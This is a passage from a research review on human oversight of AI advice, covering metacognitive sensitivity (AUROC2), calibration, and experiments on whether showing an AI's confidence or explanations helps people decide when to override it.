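The person adds almost nothing to an AI that is right 95% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.80, which is close to the best in Cacioli's comparison. She should override it in only 0.4% of cases, since even its low-confidence answers are usually better than hers. If its sensitivity were near perfect, she could remove more than a third of its errors. A model that becomes more accurate than its overseers therefore needs much higher sensitivity for their own answers to be useful.

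In practice, people who are less accurate than an AI can still help improve on its accuracy. In the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. Combining them, with people judging the cases where the AI was unsure, raised accuracy to 89.3%.

People do not always achieve such gains when they make the final choice themselves. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. In the three studies where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, their final decisions were better than both their first answers and the AI's. In the four where the AI was more accurate, their final decisions were worse than the AI's.

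Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts point to a different explanation. In those four studies, clinicians who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, while those who were wrong when the AI was right switched only 16% to 41% of the time. The clinicians did worse than the AI mainly because they rejected its right answers, so they needed a lower switch point, not more encouragement to correct it.

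An overseer can also look up a source, run code or ask a colleague instead of relying on her own first answer. If this checking makes her right 90% of the time, and the AI is right 95% of the time with an AUROC2 of 0.80, she would check 13% of its answers and raise joint accuracy to 96.1%. Li and Steyvers suggest a similar arrangement for AI systems, in which a small, cheap model answers first and a larger one takes over when the small model's confidence is low. Sensitivity remains valuable as models improve if doubtful cases can go to a person or system more likely to get them right.

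### Should systems report their sensitivity?

A buyer who compared only accuracy would choose an AI that is right 66% of the time over one that is right 55%, and could end up with the worse adviser. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that AI systems should report their long-run metacognitive sensitivity as well as their accuracy and their confidence in each answer. They also discuss having the system explain how it reached its decision and its confidence.

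Lee and colleagues draw on research with pairs of people. In an experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, two people judged which of two displays contained a higher-contrast pattern and discussed their answers when they disagreed. When the two had similar ability, they did better together than the better of them did alone, and a model in which they told each other how confident they were fitted the results well. Later work found that pairs benefited more when their members' confidence better distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that users need to know how far an AI's confidence can be trusted before they can decide how much weight to give it.

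These findings support building AIs with sensitive confidence, but they don't show that users would benefit from seeing a measure of that sensitivity, such as AUROC2. If an AI is well calibrated, its confidence in an answer already gives the chance that the answer is right, and AUROC2 adds nothing to that decision. If it is poorly calibrated, AUROC2 doesn't show where the switch point lies. The calibrated and overconfident AIs described earlier have the same AUROC2, but their switch points are 55% and 90%. A short table of how often the AI has been right at each level of confidence would help an overseer more. AUROC2 is more useful for choosing between systems or deciding whether to show confidence at all.

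Lee and colleagues accept that a value such as a meta-d′ of 3.2 would mean little to most people. They suggest a thermometer-like scale from no sensitivity to high sensitivity, or five to ten minutes of training with examples of a sensitive and an insensitive AI. They also suggest that the M-ratio may be easier to interpret because its ideal value is 1. But the M-ratio adjusts for skill, so AUROC2, used together with accuracy, is a better choice for an overseer.

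They leave open whether the AI itself or a separate monitor should produce the report. The figure has to come from a record of marked answers, so a separate monitor with access to those marks seems safer. The record should involve the same kind of task and the same source of confidence as the overseer's work.

Lee and colleagues present no data of their own and say that researchers still need to test whether reporting sensitivity helps more than reporting accuracy alone. Even telling people an AI's accuracy does not guarantee that they will use its answers well. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time, but people were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers and could have done much better by copying them.

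The closest test of the proposal concerns calibration. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants identified the cities in photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during ten practice trials. The share who recognised an overconfident AI rose from 26% to 74%.

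The warning hardly improved people's decisions. With the overconfident AI, they accepted wrong advice less often than in the first experiment but also rejected right advice more often. Their accuracy improved on their first answers by 8.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the first experiment, a difference well within chance. The warning gave only the direction of the error, so people still did not know where to put their switch point. They also lost trust in the AI's answers, although its accuracy had not changed. A report of low sensitivity could reduce trust in the same way, if users take it as a sign that the answers themselves are bad.

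## Does showing people the AI's confidence improve their decisions in practice?

When people can see an AI's confidence, they usually follow its confident answers more often, but in most experiments their decisions improved little or not at all. The outcome seems to depend on how well the displayed confidence distinguishes the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones, whether people know something the AI doesn't, how the confidence is presented, and whether they answer before seeing the AI's answer.

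### More selective reliance, but the same accuracy

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people recruited online to predict whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight details about each individual, such as age and occupation, and, for each detail, how many in ten people who shared it earned that much. They practised on 20 individuals with feedback, then judged 40 more. For each individual, they made their own prediction before choosing between it and the AI's. Half the participants also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

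The AI's confidence matched its accuracy well, and the researchers chose individuals so that its confidence ranged evenly from 50% to 100%. On such a set, a calibrated AI is right 75% of the time and has an AUROC2 of about 0.72. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own.

People who saw the AI's confidence relied on the AI more selectively. They chose its prediction more often than people without the display when its confidence was above 80%, but there was little difference at lower levels. People without the display chose the AI about equally often whatever its confidence. The pattern was the same for participants who had to choose without seeing the AI's prediction. But the display did not make final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues broke down reliance by the AI's confidence but not by whether its prediction was right, and they did not measure people's confidence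 in their own predictions.

The display could do little to improve decisions. Participants were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was lowest, so there was no switch point, and they would have done best by accepting every prediction. Even if they had been right 65% of the time at every level of the AI's confidence, keeping their own prediction whenever that confidence was below 65% would have given an accuracy of about 77%, only two percentage points better than the AI. An experiment with 36 people in each group could easily miss a difference that small. The display did make participants more willing to accept high-confidence predictions, but they rarely disagreed with those anyway.

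*Too Sure for Our Own Good* reports a better result, with well-calibrated confidence scores raising accuracy by 20% among 184 people solving logic puzzles. The experiment mainly compared well-calibrated scores with miscalibrated ones, so it is stronger evidence for calibrating scores well than for displaying them.

### How much of a model's sensitivity reaches its readers?

Chatbots do not normally display a confidence figure, so users have to judge an answer by its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well they can do this. In the first set of experiments, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from one of three models and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from token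 probabilities and did not show to participants.

| Model | Questions | AUROC2 of the model's internal confidence | AUROC2 of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the estimates follow bell curves, an AUROC2 of 0.75 means that the average estimates for right and wrong answers are about one standard deviation apart, and 0.59 means the gap is about a third of that. Most of the information in the models' internal confidence therefore did not reach readers. They also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

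Some of this gap may come from the method. The researchers chose questions on which the model's internal confidence varied widely, which makes it easier for that confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their printed formula for AUROC2 also counts ties as zero. This would lower people's scores more than the model's, because people tend to repeat round numbers and exact token probabilities rarely tie. If the calculation followed that formula and 10% of people's pairs were ties, counting each tie as half would raise their AUROC2 from 0.59 to 0.64.

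A second set of experiments, with 179 people, varied the wording. The researchers told the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to write a long explanation, a short one or none. Different people saw different versions of the same answer, so the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. People still gave the highest estimates after "I am sure" and the lowest after "I am not sure", with all three models.

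Length had a similar effect. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was. Yet AUROC2 was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, so the extra text did not help people recognise errors. Both values are close to chance, probably in part because the randomly assigned wording was often misleading.

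To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. If the model was unsure of an answer, for example, they kept only the ratings from people who had read the "I am not sure" version. For all three models, these ratings were better calibrated and more sensitive than the ratings of the default explanations, although people's calibration generally remained worse than the model's.

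This was a simulation, since no participant used a model that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers set the boundaries between the three wordings using the same data, but found that the exact boundaries made little difference. The simulation measured beliefs about the AI's answers, so it is not evidence that people would make better decisions.

Developers must also choose which internal signal to pass on. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* compared three signals for the same 554 moves that GPT-4.1 made in a collaborative puzzle. Raw token probabilities were overconfident. Asking the model about its belief separately from the move gave the best combination of sensitivity and calibration.

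### Sensitivity where people and the AI disagree

An AI's overall AUROC2 can overstate how useful its confidence is as advice, because advice changes the outcome only where the person would have answered differently. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions. On 60 easy ones, it has high confidence and both it and the person are right. On the other 40, its confidence is equally low throughout and it is right half the time. Its AUROC2 is 0.88. But the person and the AI disagree only on questions among those 40, where the person cannot use the AI's confidence to tell which of its answers to accept.

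Confidence was little help with disagreements in two quiz tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised for 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In the bonus rounds, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before giving a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The team correctly answered nitrogen. One AI agreed with 87% confidence, but the other answered carbon with 93%. The team kept its answer and scored, but would have been wrong if it had followed the more confident AI.

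The teams made 1,440 decisions of this kind. When people and AI disagreed, using the models' confidence to pick an answer worked barely better than chance. This was partly because different developers had built the agents, so 93% confidence from one did not mean the same as 93% from another. Even if two agents' confidence separated their own right and wrong answers fairly well, a team might still not have known which agent to believe.

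The distinction between all questions and the critical ones also matters for people's confidence in their own final answers. Suppose 100 people answer two questions, and 90 get the easy one right while 30 get the hard one right. If everyone reports 90% confidence on the first and 30% on the second, their confidence is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC2 across both questions is 0.81. But for either question alone, AUROC2 is 0.5, because the people who got it wrong were as confident as those who got it right.

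Researchers call the second kind of sensitivity "within-item" discrimination. Displaying the AI's confidence could raise overall sensitivity just by showing everyone which questions are hard, without improving within-item discrimination. Knowing which questions are hard helps an overseer decide where to spend her time, but it doesn't help her judge whether her own answer to a hard question is right.

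### Whether the person has something to add

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers point out that most studies of displayed confidence have used an AI that outperforms people. In these studies, accepting more of the AI's answers usually raises accuracy even if people cannot tell which answers are right. So it matters whether people have any independent knowledge to use when the AI is unsure.

Zhang and colleagues tried giving half of their participants information the AI lacked. For this group, they trained the AI without marital status, the most informative detail, and told participants that only they could see it. This made no significant difference to how often people chose the AI's prediction. The extra information was also not very useful, since leaving it out lowered the AI's accuracy on test data only from 84% to 83%.

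The multiple-choice questions in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues came from specialist subjects that few participants knew. After estimating whether the model was right, participants gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. Those working with GPT-3.5 answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 52% for the model, and those working with PaLM2 answered 45% correctly, compared with 47%. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Better information about the model's confidence could have helped them decide when to doubt its answer, but not which other answer to choose.

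The quiz players had much more to add, because the organisers used questions written to be hard for people and AI in different ways. AI agents had trouble with indirect references and cultural knowledge, while people had trouble with precise facts and links between distant subjects. Teams of people and AI did better than either did alone. Gor and colleagues found that teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of opportunities and dropped a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. In 5.5% of cases, teams reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AIs had given at first. However, every team saw the confidence figures, so the tournaments cannot show how much those figures contributed.

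The players also had to decide when to let an AI act alone. In the tossup rounds, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong interruption lost the team points. Teams could silence an AI teammate in advance, so they had to judge it without seeing its answer. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether they silenced it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by silencing AIs than they would have by leaving them active, and the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of their decisions came later than they should have, often after the AI had lost them points. People can therefore use an AI's track record to decide fairly well when to rely on it, even without seeing its confidence, but they need time to observe that record.

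Explanations can also help domain experts judge their own limits. In two experiments described in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made repeated predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the explanation showed them that the AI reasoned differently from them, which made them less overconfident. The results support teaching experts how an AI works before they use it, but the experiments did not test showing the AI's confidence in each answer.

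### Numbers, categories and explanations

Two studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compared ways of presenting an AI's answers to reasoning problems. In one, 100 university students worked on ten visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel from eight options. Twenty students worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the AI, or the AI's probability for each option. In the other study, 80 students answered ten logic questions from a law school admission test. They all saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with the AI's explanation, an expert's explanation, or the AI's probabilities. In both studies, the researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

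| Task | What people saw besides the answer | Right AI answers accepted | AI errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
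| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

An error counts as corrected only if the person found the right answer, so spotting the AI's mistake but choosing another wrong answer does not count.

On the visual puzzles, people shown probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as people shown explanations. But each group had only 20 people and 80 chances to correct an error, and the difference among the four AI groups was not statistically significant (p = .055). Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time, compared with 53.5% to 60.5% in the four AI groups, which did not differ significantly from one another.

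The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, and DCNet, a neural network trained on this type of puzzle, supplied the probabilities. If one system's mistakes were easier to notice, people would have corrected more of them regardless of the format.

People may not have used all the information in the probabilities. The researchers considered a simple rule that accepts the AI's answer when its highest probability is far above its second highest, and otherwise keeps the participant's answer. They calculated that this rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the participants. It accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers and corrected slightly fewer of the AI's errors than people did. The researchers applied the rule after the experiment, so it needs to be tested on new data.

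On the logic questions, the formats ranked in the opposite order. People who saw the AI's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its errors, which suggests they were more sensitive to its mistakes. They were the only group more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. Probabilities made people more sceptical in general. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those who saw probabilities corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the AI's errors but accepted 7.5 points fewer of its right answers.

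One possible explanation is the quality of the probabilities. On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5 often assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer, so users had little warning of its errors. On the visual puzzles, DCNet spread its probabilities more widely. Because the AI, the task and the quality of the signal all changed together, the experiments do not show that numbers suit visual tasks and explanations suit verbal ones. The article also reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction on the logic questions, so one of the two is probably a mistake, but the 24-point gain in accuracy from explanations is large.

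Another possible reason is that a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. Specialist exam questions do not, which may be why, in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations only made people more confident. A larger experiment suggests the benefit may not be general, even for logic questions. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten problems modelled on the same admission test. Participants saw an AI's answer alone, its full reasoning followed by the answer, or a summary of the reasoning beside the answer. People who saw the summary performed no better than those who saw only the answer.

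Explanations that list influential features have even less support. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues gave nine people a chart of how much each detail had contributed to the AI's income prediction. They hoped an unclear chart would warn people that a prediction was uncertain, but people chose the AI about equally often at every level of its confidence, as they had with no display. A sample of nine is too small to rule out a modest effect, but showing the confidence figure produced a visible change in groups of the same size.

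Categories such as "low" and "high" are easier to read than percentages but give less detail. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compared three ways of showing an AI's confidence: the original figures, recalibrated figures and categories. It measured people's own calibration error, using the reliability term of the Brier score. Between the first and third phases of the experiment, this error stayed at 0.067 with categories and fell from 0.063 to 0.041 with the original figures. The recalibrated figures brought no improvement either, so the numerical format alone does not explain the gain from the original figures.

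### Answering before seeing the AI

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer judge independently, so a disagreement with the AI is a sign that one of them is wrong. But they may also become attached to their own answer. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, when people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only about a third of the time.

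Another experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* followed 27 students who answered each visual puzzle three times: before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and after seeing an explanation. The researchers told them the AI was right about 76% of the time, but the reported percentages imply that it was right on only 108 of the 206 trials with complete data, or 52%. Copying every AI answer would therefore have raised the students' accuracy by only about two percentage points.

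When the AI was right, the students' final answers, given after seeing the AI's, were right 65% of the time. In the later study, where people saw the AI's answer from the start, those given explanations or probabilities accepted 76% to 84% of its right answers. This may be because answering first makes people less willing to accept advice, but the later puzzles were also harder, which could have made people rely more on the AI. A proper test would give everyone the same puzzles and randomly assign people to see the AI's answer either from the start or after answering on their own.

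The students were also less likely to change their initial answers when they were more confident in them. For each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds that they adopted a conflicting AI answer were about 42% lower. This is sensible only if people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, because otherwise they keep their mistakes as firmly as their correct answers.

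Having two AI advisers can make people more attached to their first answer. Gor and colleagues found that when a quiz team's answer was wrong and one of its AI teammates agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. Strong teams were especially prone to this. Explanations that referred to specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations and wording similar to the question, differed from those that predicted whether it was right, such as coherent reasoning.

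### Confidence in one's own answer

One part of an AI's advice can change people's accuracy while another changes their confidence. Among the 27 students who answered in three stages, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but left average confidence at about 3.6 out of 5. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.8 but did not improve accuracy, which was 48.8%.

In other experiments, people's confidence also rose without a matching gain in accuracy. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), people judged claims before and after receiving AI advice in several rhetorical styles, including Socratic questions. They became more confident with every style, even those that did not improve their accuracy. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment on reasoning summaries, people overestimated their performance whether they saw the answer alone, a summary or the full reasoning.

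Seeing the AI's confidence can also change a person's confidence in her own judgement, which she needs in order to decide whether to override the AI. If her self-confidence rises and falls with the AI's confidence, it no longer provides an independent check. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's confidence. Koch notes that immediate feedback during the task reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

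## Can people correct for an AI that is overconfident or underconfident?

If an AI's confidence is too high or too low overall but still separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a user can in theory correct for the bias fully by moving her switch point. People can quickly learn to do this when they find out after every answer whether the AI was right. Without that feedback, they tend to take the AI's confidence at face value.

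### Learning from 50 answers

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI was right in each of 50 trials. Participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw the AI's answer about which colour was most common and its confidence, to the nearest 10%. After each judgement, they immediately learned whether it was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

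The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four versions of its confidence. In the standard version, typical confidence was 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones. The overconfident version typically gave 88% and 50%, and the underconfident version 50% and 12%. These three versions had the same nearly perfect sensitivity, with an AUROC2 above 0.99, and differed only in bias. The reversed version gave 27% to right answers and 73% to wrong ones.

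| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI did as well as people with the standard one. In the overconfident group, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants judged to be correct fell from 62% to 19%. Someone who judged the AI correct whenever its confidence was above 50% would have stayed at about 75% accuracy in this group, so participants must have adjusted for the overconfidence.

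Part of the improvement came from people learning that the AI's confidence was worth following, which is separate from correcting for bias. In the standard group, the same simple rule would have given about 97% accuracy from the start, but people began at 62%. The similar final scores are therefore better evidence that people corrected for bias than the size of the gains is.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. The reversed figures were as informative as the standard ones, but to use them, participants had to give up the belief that higher confidence means an answer is more likely to be right.

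### One update, step by step

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into her own estimate, v, of the chance that the AI is right:

logit(v) = b + w × logit(c).

Baseline trust, b, raises or lowers a person's estimate at every level of AI confidence. The weight, w, is how strongly she responds to differences in that confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, her estimate equals the AI's stated confidence.

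After each answer, she calculates a prediction error, δ = g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. She then updates both values:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × logit(c).

The learning rates, α_b and α_w, set the size of each step, and they differ between right and wrong answers.

Suppose a user of the overconfident AI starts with a b of 0.62 and a w of 0.60, close to the model's fitted averages. The AI reports 70% confidence, which is 0.85 in log-odds. She estimates the log-odds that the AI is right as 0.62 + 0.60 × 0.85 = 1.13, which is a 76% chance. The answer turns out to be wrong, so δ is −0.76.

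After errors, the learning rates in this group were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w. Her b falls by 0.46 × 0.76 = 0.35, to 0.27, and her w falls by 0.05 × 0.76 × 0.85 = 0.03, to 0.57. The next time the AI reports 70% confidence, she will give it a 68% chance of being right.

Right answers mainly change the weight, w, for which the learning rate was then 0.55. If the AI next reports 90% and is right, her w rises from 0.57 to 0.79. She therefore pays more attention to the AI's reported confidence after a confident success, whereas a confident error makes her more sceptical in general.

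By trial 50, the group's average b had fallen to −1.9 and its w had risen to about 2.8. With those values, a person considers the AI more likely right than wrong only when its confidence is above about 66%. That threshold was about 26% at the start, and the ideal threshold was about 75%.

The model matched 75% of participants' judgements. In the reversed group, people who learned ended with an average w of −2.15, while those who did not learn ended at 0.01. The non-learners had apparently stopped using the AI's confidence without working out that it was backwards. Their fitted learning rates were much lower, but this is largely another way of saying that they did not learn.

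The experiment made learning unusually easy. An AI that is wrong half the time makes about 25 errors in 50 answers, while one that is wrong 5% of the time makes two or three. The AI's right and wrong answers were also four standard deviations apart in confidence, compared with about 1.2 for the best language model in Cacioli's atlas. With more overlap, participants would have learned less from each outcome. They also had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's answer.

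### Biased confidence without feedback

In the city-photograph experiments by Li and colleagues, the AI was right 70% of the time and participants were right about 65% of the time alone. The first experiment gave no feedback. Average AI confidence differed between three groups of 42 people:

| Average AI confidence | Rate at which people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from advice |
|---|---|---|
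| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence or underconfidence in the AI lowered people's accuracy by about five points. Only 29% of those who used the underconfident AI and 26% of those who used the overconfident one recognised the bias. In the second experiment, a warning and ten practice trials with feedback helped people notice the bias but hardly improved their decisions. The AI makes only about three errors in ten trials, which may be too few for people to learn how far to adjust.

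Noticing an AI's errors can make people trust it less for some time. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), as few as five miscalibrated answers lowered trust in later interactions, and confident errors lowered it most. When the AI was miscalibrated on only one type of question, people's trust fell for that type, which suggests that they can learn where an AI is unreliable. But lower trust is a poor correction if it also leads them to reject right answers.

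In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, every participant solved the same 20 puzzles with one simulated AI, which was right on ten. An answer counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the answers were calibrated and by only 2 points when they were miscalibrated. These results appear to show a much larger effect of miscalibration, but they compare two kinds of answers from the same AI, not two different AIs.

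The AI's confidence was always higher for right answers than for wrong ones among the eight calibrated answers, and always lower among the seven miscalibrated ones. It was medium on the other five. The comparison therefore varies sensitivity, not bias. Over the whole set, confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, and rescaling it could not have helped.

The experiment does show that people readily take an AI's confidence at face value. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, participants mostly switched to the AI's answer if its confidence was high and mostly kept their own if it was low. They also abandoned right answers more often when the AI was wrong with high confidence than with low confidence.

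### People's own confidence drifts towards the AI's

A user also needs to know how likely she is to be right herself, and working with an AI can change her estimate of this. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also 80%. Without its help, participants were right on about 64% of questions.

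In the second round, people's average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's, although they rated their confidence on each question before seeing the AI's answer to it. It remained closer in the third round, which they completed without the AI. The effect was similar whether people received advice from the AI, had their answers combined with its answers, or only watched it decide.

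For 201 of the 270 participants, moving their confidence towards the AI's made their calibration worse in the second round, because they were overconfident but still less confident than the AI. Someone who is right 64% of the time but comes to feel 80% sure will keep her own answer whenever the AI reports less than 80% confidence, although she should switch at 64%. Among people who received advice, those with worse calibration rejected more of the AI's right answers and made less accurate final decisions, though both correlations were modest.

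Feedback weakened the drift, which persisted without it. When people learned after each question whether they had been right, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was not clearly different in the third round from the first.

All participants worked with an AI that had the same average confidence, and no group completed the second round without an AI. The design therefore can't fully separate drift towards the AI from changes that come with practice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* offers a better comparison, because its participants saw the same AI's predictions with different levels of certainty.

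In that experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. The AI was right on about 94% of images, but its original probability estimates were too cautious for that accuracy. The recalibrated estimates were much more extreme, and over 80% of them were either at most 10% or at least 90%. Only the cautious estimates improved people's own calibration, by making people's later judgements less extreme.

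People who saw the cautious figures picked up the AI's general caution, which happened to suit overconfident novices. They did not become better than the other groups at telling the two types of cell apart, and they did not learn which cells deserved more doubt. The AI's confidence thus changed people's metacognitive bias but gave them no clear advantage in sensitivity.

### Deliberately overconfident advice

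If people ignore too much good advice, exaggerating its confidence might help. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* with four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

The researchers first trained a model on several thousand responses to predict how people react to advice. They then searched for the change to the stated confidence that would most improve the model's predicted final answers, using the formula

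displayed confidence = σ(α × logit(c) + β),

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. With α and β both set to 1, for example, 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 96%.

The modified advice led new participants, about 50 per task, to more accurate final answers on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with British participants, the exaggerated version raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities, compared with the original advice.

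This rescaling works by making people accept more advice, and it adds no sensitivity. Accepting more advice helps when the adviser is much more accurate than the person, as it was on paintings, where the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% of the time. The smaller gap in accuracy may explain why overconfidence was harmful in the city-photograph experiments by Li and colleagues, where the AI was only about five percentage points more accurate than its users.

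Participants received no feedback on individual questions, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time. Li and Steyvers's results suggest that users with feedback would learn to discount the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not currently suitable for practical use.

### Fitting the AI's confidence to the person's

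Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, give a different explanation for why calibrated confidence can fail. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act when either her own confidence or the AI's rises. They prove that, in some situations, no one who decides this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

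Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate whether a treatment will help. The AI reports either 40% or 60%, and the doctor is either doubtful or hopeful. All four combinations are equally common, and the treatment actually helps this often:

| | Doctor doubtful | Doctor hopeful |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports 40% | 0% | 80% |
| AI reports 60% | 90% | 30% |

The AI is calibrated, because the rows average 40% and 60%, matching its reports. The doctor's judgement is also informative, since the treatment works 55% of the time when she is hopeful and 45% when she is not. But the treatment usually fails when she is hopeful and the AI reports 60%. The best policy is to treat only the patients in the 80% and 90% cells, which gives the right decision 85% of the time. A doctor who treats when she is hopeful and the AI reports 40% will also treat when she is hopeful and it reports 60%, so she can make the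 right decision at most 75% of the time.

An AI's confidence is "human-aligned" if the chance of the outcome never falls when the person's confidence and the AI's both rise or stay the same. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would show 0% or 90% to a doubtful doctor and 80% or 30% to a hopeful one. Unlike ordinary rescaling, this method can add sensitivity, because it uses the person's judgement as new information. It requires the person to state their confidence before seeing the AI's.

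Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present their theory partly as an explanation of Vodrahalli and colleagues' result, but it cannot explain why exaggerating the AI's confidence helped. The formula used to exaggerate it keeps the confidence values in the same order, so it doesn't remove any misalignment. The simpler explanation is that people accepted more good advice.

The 2023 evidence for alignment is also limited. In existing data on the same four tasks, people given advice outperformed the AI alone only at recognising cities, where the AI's confidence was best aligned with theirs. The researchers urge caution because the tasks differ in many other ways.

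Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez later ran an experiment with 703 people, reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, both before and after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. When their first guess was not the best one, participants in the better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often.

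That comparison changed people's own evidence, which a developer usually can't do. A more practical test kept the cards as misleading as in the worst-aligned group and adjusted the AI's confidence by multicalibration. This raised the share of best guesses by only about two percentage points, both among people who had started with the best guess and among those who had not. The evidence for the increase was strong in the first group but weak in the second.

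### When nobody marks the answers

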